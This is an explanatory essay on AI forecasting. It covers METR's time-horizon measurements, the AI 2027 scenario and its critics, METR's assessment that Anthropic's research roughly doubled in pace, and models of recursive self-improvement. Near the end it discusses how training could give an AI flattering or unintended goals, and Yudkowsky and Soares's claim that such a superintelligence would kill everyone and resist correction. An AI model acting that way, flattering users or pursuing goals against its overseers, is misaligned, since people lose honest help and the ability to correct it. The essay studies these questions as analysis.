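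*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 commentary, put the faster trend at tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from its successes and failures. The slowdown hasn't come yet. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is again about tenfold a year.

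### When the models outgrew the tasks

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low, and she explained why in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

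The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find where a curve crosses 50%, researchers need plenty of tasks that the system fails. If it succeeds at nearly everything, many curves fit the results equally well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

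METR responded to this problem with harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added far longer tasks and some that require judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

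The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data.

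### What a time horizon leaves out

The measure has good construct validity for the work METR chose, which is self-contained programming and research engineering with clear standards of success. It is a poorer guide to a whole job, partly because the people METR times come to each task without background, so they resemble new hires more than experienced staff. A computer can also score most of the answers, but work that passes may still be poor. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

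METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, but a time horizon for programming can't support that claim by itself.

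Equal steps on the graph may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may account for some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, but it can't explain why growth stayed fast once horizons had passed several hours.

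An AI could have an infinite time horizon without having unlimited intelligence. If it completes 60% of tasks regardless of their length, its 50% horizon is infinite because its success rate never falls to 50%, yet it fails 40% of the time. Ord warned about this kind of infinity, which comes from the scale. METR also bases a task's length on the time taken by people who finished it, so an AI with an infinite horizon might only be about as dependable as those people.

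### A scenario with dates

Kokotajlo and four co-authors used METR's measure in forecasting for a scenario they published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible" about how superintelligence might arrive, and wrote one ending in which the race continues and another in which it slows. The story follows a fictional company whose AI systems speed up its own research:

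| Date in the scenario | What its AI can do | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Assist with programming and research | 1.5 times |
| March 2027 | Outperform the best human programmers | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Outperform every human AI researcher | 50 times |

In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. A speed of 4 means the scenario's AI company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in four weeks without AI. The figure leaves out growth in computing power, which AI 2027 treats as the other half of AI progress.

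Many readers took 2027 for the authors' central estimate. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year when a forecaster thinks delays of ten or twenty years are possible but doesn't expect AI to arrive much before the most likely year.

AI 2027 forecast when a superhuman programmer would arrive by extending METR's trend to the time horizon it estimated such a system would need. A second method started from a benchmark and added time for the gaps between it and real programming work.

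### The dispute over the curve

The best-known criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the few hundred lines of code behind the forecast. Much of the critique concerned simulations in which the horizon grew faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, all of them together take

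5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

so the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months wherever it starts. This is singular growth, and it makes the present abilities of AI matter surprisingly little. Suppose a superhuman programmer needs a horizon of 2,000 hours. If doublings always take five months, an AI that starts at one minute gets there 30 months later than one that starts at an hour. On the accelerating curve it gets there only seven months later.

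There was reason to expect some acceleration. A system able to do month-long projects may need few extra skills to do year-long ones, and if AI matches people on tasks of every length, its horizon must eventually become infinite. But these arguments don't justify choosing 10% in particular, or starting the acceleration in 2025. *The practical value of flawed models* describes a separate trial of the simulation, with the probability of such growth set to about zero because it looked suspicious.

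titotal also objected that the curves and published graphs didn't match past data closely enough. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the challenge but thought titotal's demands went too far in several places. One of the scenario's authors defended publishing even a badly flawed model, because doing so showed where the dates came from and let others criticise or improve it. titotal had been able to write the critique for exactly that reason, and praised the authors' openness. Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, released a revised model in June 2025, which in titotal's view met some of the objections but left most of them standing.

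### The AI Futures Model

The team's next forecasting tool, the AI Futures Model, appeared around the end of 2025. It estimates how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, a company needs to reach the Automated Coder milestone. The model originally based this estimate on time horizons. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

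By August 2026 the team preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, instead of time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In a simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

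Measurements of current uplift vary widely. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026, while a METR experiment found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, and 1.2 gives May 2029. Forecasts also depend on the structure of the model. In February, METR's Thomas Kwa built a simpler version with eight parameters, which predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032.

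### Grading the scenario

Because *AI 2027* contained dated numbers, people could start marking it within months. Here are some of its forecasts:

| Forecast | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

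In the first three comparisons, the authors grade their own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that progress on the scenario's measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They got this figure by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, which they considered a worse summary. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July, and to between 70% and 90% in August.

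The time horizon forecast was awkward to grade because the authors had shared a graph that contained an error. The horizon for 80% success was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their actual model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. Outsiders had noticed the shortfall against the graph earlier. When tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-5 had a 25-minute horizon, a reader replied that the graph showed four hours by the end of the year and called this strong evidence against the accelerating curve. The reader was right about the published forecast. The model's central run was closer to the actual pace, but it deserves less credit because the public hadn't seen it beforehand.

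In February the authors also judged that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted. They reversed this in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, five months ahead of the scenario. This figure isn't directly comparable with the scenario's speeds, which cover algorithms only. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also put progress several months ahead, but he relied on the same METR assessment, so his verdict adds little independent support.

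### New predictions or only new dates

The authors have changed their forecasts repeatedly. These are their medians for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Forecasters should move their dates when they learn something, so each change should be judged by whether it exposed them to a new test. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median was more than two years later than the scenario's date, and by August most of that gap had gone. A critic could see this as moving the date back and forth to suit the latest news.

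The April revision did so in part. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. METR's later results could have contradicted this change, and the 3.6 months reported in November suggests that it was in the right direction but slightly too small. Kokotajlo also estimated that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, and nobody can check the new estimate until an Automated Coder exists.

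The August version of the model soon failed a test. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. If the estimate from METR's assessment is right, the model badly underestimated the speedup, whereas its critics had feared it would overestimate it. Lifland and colleagues reported the failure themselves and listed possible causes, but reached no firm conclusion.

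They also kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. The surviving runs put the median arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in February 2027, but slowed down when the authors also required them to match an estimate for May 2026. This is accommodation, so the runs' fit to November's figure is not evidence for them. The resulting forecasts are risky, though. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

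That researcher is roughly an AI system that a company would choose over the best human team in the world without AI, even if that meant firing all its human researchers. No company will ever face exactly that choice, so in December 2027 well-informed people could still disagree about whether the milestone has been reached. A threshold for measured research speed, or for the share of projects that AI completes without help, would be easier to judge.

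### Todd's comparison of forecasters

A pace of 75% or 90% looks better when compared with other forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

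| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
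| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He considers *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, even though events moved more slowly than it described.

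That result is some evidence in the scenario's favor, because its rivals made different predictions about the same questions and did worse. But Todd chose the questions, and most of them depend on whether AI improved faster after 2024 than before, which it did, so they are much closer to one test than to six. Anyone who had taken the consensus and predicted something faster would have scored well, even without a theory of why. Todd also compares mostly single numbers with outcomes, which shows whose forecasts were too slow but not whether events given a 20% chance happened about one time in five.

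Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and he finds none. So far, then, they have underestimated what AI can do and what people will pay for it, but not how much it changes the rest of the economy. None of his questions covers whether progress accelerates dramatically once AI does the research. *AI 2027* predicts that it will, and most of the scenario's dates for that fall in the coming year.

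## Recursive self-improvement: from an idea to a measured threshold

The future dates in *AI 2027* depend on recursive self-improvement. For years people argued about it with words and equations. By July 2026, Anthropic's safety policy included a numerical threshold for something close to it. Starting in August, outside researchers spent eleven weeks estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

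### What the "self" is

Cunningham and colleagues think the phrase "recursive self-improvement" may have originated with Yudkowsky in 2001. He was describing a "seed AI", a program that would understand its own code well enough to rewrite it, and would then use its greater intelligence to rewrite the code again. "Self" clearly refers here to a single program that edits its own code.

Today's AI systems don't improve in this way. People at a company use one model to write code, run experiments and produce data, and then train another model. The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has changed along with the technology. Cunningham and colleagues observe that, in its widest sense, it means a technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could describe almost any technology in history. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it only for a technology that has fully automated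 its own improvement. Other writers require acceleration but not full automation.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. Claude has not improved itself if the self is a single model, since its successor is a different system. If the self is a company with its staff, computers and models, then self-improvement has been going on for years, with people making many of the decisions. Salvaggio is concerned with those decisions. A loop can run without people only if some automatic signal replaces their judgement, and such signals work best where a computer can check the answer.

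Ord's work on generation times gives a reason to keep the definition broad. The loops he compares run through software tools, training methods and chip factories, and a definition limited to programs that rewrite themselves would leave most of them out. But on a broad definition, "recursive self-improvement has begun" says very little. A speaker might mean any of these claims:

- AI speeds up AI research.
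- The speed-up grows as AI improves.
- The acceleration sustains itself, so it would continue even if the company got no more computing power or staff.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index. If AI raises that to 20 points every year, it has sped up the research, but the speed-up isn't growing. If the models instead gain 20 points one year, 30 the next and 45 the year after, the speed-up may be growing. To know whether it sustains itself, we would also have to know whether the gains would have kept rising without the new computers the company bought each year.

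### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's policy calls its threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

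This threshold is much closer to an operational definition than anything in Good's argument, although people could still disagree about which measure to use, how long a "sustained" rate must last, and what counts as plausible. The loose wording about causes is appropriate for a warning that should come before anyone is certain. The threshold also doesn't require AI to do the research alone. METR had criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

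A company could cross this threshold without an intelligence explosion following, because the threshold requires only that AI double the pace and that the pace then hold steady. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### What METR measured

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try them.

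The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, the statistics place models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic's version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

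| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only errors in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternative distributions fit the data about equally well. This is the problem of scale that Ord illustrated with chess. Nobody knows whether a point at the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down, so a change in slope partly reflects how the index spaces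 its points.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower conclusion applied only to well-specified tasks, and not everyone on its team agreed with it.

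### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed heavily in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

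*nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes another explanation for why Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because they weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in 2024, so its later speedup may be the same one-time gain from reasoning training, arriving later.

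If reasoning training accounts for the change, Anthropic's pace should stay level, and OpenAI, which has already had its gain, should not speed up again. If AI assistance accounts for it instead, both companies should keep accelerating, because OpenAI's researchers use coding agents heavily too.

Part of the change may also be a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit fairly well if Anthropic's larger Mythos models brought a sudden gain and progress then ran at 1.63 times its earlier pace. The unreleased models weaken the case for a jump alone. Mowshowitz notes that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

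The evidence that might settle the matter is secret. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying it could help other developers go faster. Even for those who saw it, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". An outside judgement based on secret data is still better than a company's unsupported word, but nobody else can repeat the analysis or find a mistake in it.

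### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report for August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

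Anthropic's sentence fairly reported its best guess, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading about the evidence, because no available measurement can distinguish the two values. With errors as wide as METR's, an estimate of 1.97 leaves a large chance that the true value is above 2.

The difference mattered because crossing that line has consequences under the policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. A company can reduce such disputes by stating in advance how probable a crossing must be before it acts. A rule such as "We will act once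 we think there is a 30% chance that the factor exceeds 2" would have given a clearer answer in August.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more than twofold. Her estimate depends on an assumption at each step:

1. *AI caused the doubling, and training compute kept growing at its old rate.* Progress comes from better algorithms as well as from more training compute, so the algorithms have to make up the whole difference. If they used to provide half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast. If they provided two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
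2. *Researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally.* In the simple model she uses, doubling only the labour then speeds up research by √2. To speed it up by 2 to 3 times without more experiments, labour must rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. *Ideas become harder to find.* Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. After several months, Cotra guesses that the necessary increase is about tenfold.

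Her tenfold increase means that each researcher would get ten days' work done each day, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of speedup "serial labor acceleration".

The argument magnifies any error in the figure it starts from. The table uses the first two steps and assumes that algorithms provided half of earlier progress and that AI caused the entire speed-up:

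| Speed-up in overall progress | Necessary increase in labour |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 23 times |

METR's range for the index therefore runs from a modest convenience to a transformation of research. If experiments were given more weight, so that labour counted for a third of research instead of half, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take 27 times the labour instead of nine.

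Cotra finds support in informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Staff answered with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Redwood Research thought even an earlier claim of a fourfold gain was very unlikely to be true if it meant serial acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that it still implies that a researcher's output more than doubled, if the new code is as good as the old, but others at METR disagree.

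A sceptic can also use Cotra's argument in reverse. Anyone confident that AI hasn't multiplied researchers' labour several times over should doubt that it doubled the pace of progress, and give more weight to other explanations, such as reasoning training. The argument is useful to both sides because it replaces a question about causes with one about productivity, which companies could test with experiments. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends on how strongly each improvement contributes to the next, which is a separate question.

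### Whether the loop sustains itself

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues published a model of when AI would cause a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement".

Their model describes the loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. To find the strength of a loop, they multiply the elasticities along it:

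return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each round of improvement leads to a larger one if the product is above 1, and to a smaller one if it is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They estimated from data on past models that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises a model's score on the public Epoch index by about 0.065 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point increases research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

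Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence about the size of this increase, so they made a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff had reported, each point added about 9%. A 1% improvement in algorithms would then lead to a further improvement of about 0.6%, which would lead to a still smaller one. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the effect of each point has been growing, so the loop could pass the threshold later.

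This result doesn't conflict with Cotra's estimate. If labour counts for half of research, ten times as much labour multiplies total research effort by only about 3.2, which is less than the fourfold increase that Cunningham and colleagues found insufficient. AI could be speeding up researchers greatly while the loop is still too weak to run without more computers.

The return to research is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than the model assumes, each unit of effort achieves less, and the required gain per point is higher than 15%. But better AI also brings in revenue, which companies spend on more computers. This economic loop could keep progress accelerating even if the research loop were too weak to do so on its own.

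Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the rest of the economy. The research loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could improve faster and faster at programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but much more slowly at messier work.

An acceleration could also be a temporary "growth spurt", which ends when the parts of training that AI can't improve hold back the rest.

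### Updating one link at a time

After METR's assessment, Tom Davidson used it to revise his own view of the loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links and asks what the new evidence implies about each:

| Link | Reason for revising it | Change in Davidson's view |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI provides more research labour | Labour seems to have risen more than he expected from two years' worth of gains on the index | Much stronger than he thought |
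| More labour produces more total research effort | Progress doubled though growth in training compute did not speed up | Slightly stronger |
| More research effort produces more capable AI | Some of the speed-up probably didn't come from AI | A bit stronger |

The evidence about the middle link counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. Davidson finds a moderate view more plausible, that a shortage of computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and the evidence doesn't test that view. Some algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, and a company with fixed hardware couldn't benefit from those. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks.

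Davidson points out that the result matters even to people who doubt AI's contribution. If AI provided little extra labour, then progress doubled with less extra effort, so research must be yielding more than people thought, unless hiring, experiments or some other input also grew much faster.

Davidson concludes that the evidence favours an accelerating loop but "could still go either way". A framework should let evidence affect each of its links separately, as his does. In Good's version, a doubling of progress would have been one more sign of the coming explosion. In Davidson's, it can greatly strengthen one link and barely change another, and a later experiment on computing power could weaken the middle link without affecting his estimate of the others.

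### Naam's objections and the replies

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues. But their own figures of 9% and 15% imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. If the rest of their calculation stays the same, Naam's estimate means that 16 points on the index made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a much higher figure, but self-reports of this kind have often been too high.

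In September Naam also gave a lack of visible acceleration as one reason for doubt. METR's assessment has weakened that reason, at least for Anthropic. His later criticism, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), is about what the measurements represent. It uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their AI systems perform in the companies' own research. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from index scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found for the same models in real work, and 41 times as long as those Google found. The gap for OpenAI also widened between June and October, because its internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did.

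Naam discusses three replies: that the index may be the wrong basis for comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the others, and that the companies' data may include tasks nobody could complete. A gap in level alone wouldn't refute a claim about acceleration, since a measure with the wrong units can still show growth speeding up. The slower growth is a more serious problem. If it continues, gains on well-specified tasks are a poor guide to gains in actual research. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company about to cross its own threshold, and wants it to publish data like OpenAI's.

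Salvaggio raises a similar doubt about tests that a computer can grade. In one experiment, AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and those researchers graded the agents' work. The agents could set up experiments, but they didn't use feedback well or start again when an approach had clearly failed. This is good evidence that those agents couldn't replace researchers. It has less bearing on whether AI speeds up research that people direct, because people can decide when to give up on an idea.

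The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research is unusually easy to check. For example, developers can measure exactly how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He also suggests testing how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. He thinks progress on such measures tends to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

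Critics object that much of AI's progress comes from better data, which AI can't simply produce for itself. Patel agrees about the importance of data. He helped with a study of models' initial training, which found that better data explained more of the progress since 2019 than better designs did. But most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, work that AI researchers do and AI might take over. This answers the objection for initial training, but it is less convincing for skills such as judging whether a research direction is promising, where people haven't agreed on how to mark the answers.

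### Which claims the evidence supports

The evidence supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research, at least for well-specified work at Anthropic. The size of the effect surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Reasoning training may account for part of the change, so a twofold speed-up is less certain than some speed-up.

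The claim that the speed-up is growing has weaker support. METR compared the average pace before October 2025 with the average afterwards, so its comparison can't show whether the pace rose during the later period. METR's view that AI's share of the acceleration increased from late 2025 to October 2026 is indirect evidence. If the total acceleration stayed about the same, AI's contribution must have grown as others shrank. A direct test would be whether the index rises faster in 2027 than in the past year, on a scale chosen beforehand. Experts surveyed in August 2025 gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms, would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

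Nobody has yet shown that the acceleration would sustain itself without more computing power. Anthropic's supply of computers kept growing while METR was measuring, and the best available calculation, though rough, suggests that the feedback loop is too weak. To test this more directly, a company could give some research teams a fixed amount of computing power and successively better AI assistants, and record whether each new assistant speeds up their progress by more than the last.

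## The theory that superintelligence would have alien goals, and the charge that it cannot be tested

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares predict that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would have goals that nobody intended. They think it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

### How training could produce the wrong goals

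Developers train an AI's neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers so that the network's output scores better. They don't write goals into the AI's code. Training selects for behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose users rate 1,000 answers, and in 980 cases the most helpful answer is also the most pleasing one. An AI that aims to help and an AI that aims to please would get the same ratings on those 980. Only the other 20 cases could distinguish them, and users may well prefer the flattering answer in those. The difference starts to matter when people use the AI where helping and pleasing often conflict.

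Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have goals much stranger than pleasing people. They compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. Our ancestors' desires served that end well enough at the time, but people later invented birth control, which lets them satisfy sexual desire without having children. Similarly, an AI's drives might match its developers' wishes only until the AI has the power to satisfy those drives in some other way.

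In Lakatos's terms, the theory has a hard core of claims its supporters won't give up:

- Present training methods don't reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend.
- A superintelligence with other goals would leave no room for people.
- Nobody could correct it afterwards, so the developers' method has to work the first time.

The other assumptions are adjustable, including those about which strange goals will develop, how quickly AI will improve, how it would defeat us, and how much weaker systems will misbehave. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that lessons from today's language models may not carry over to superintelligence, because AIs might redesign themselves or companies might switch to new methods. That may be true, but supporters could use it to dismiss any reassuring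 result.

### What orthogonality and instrumental convergence add

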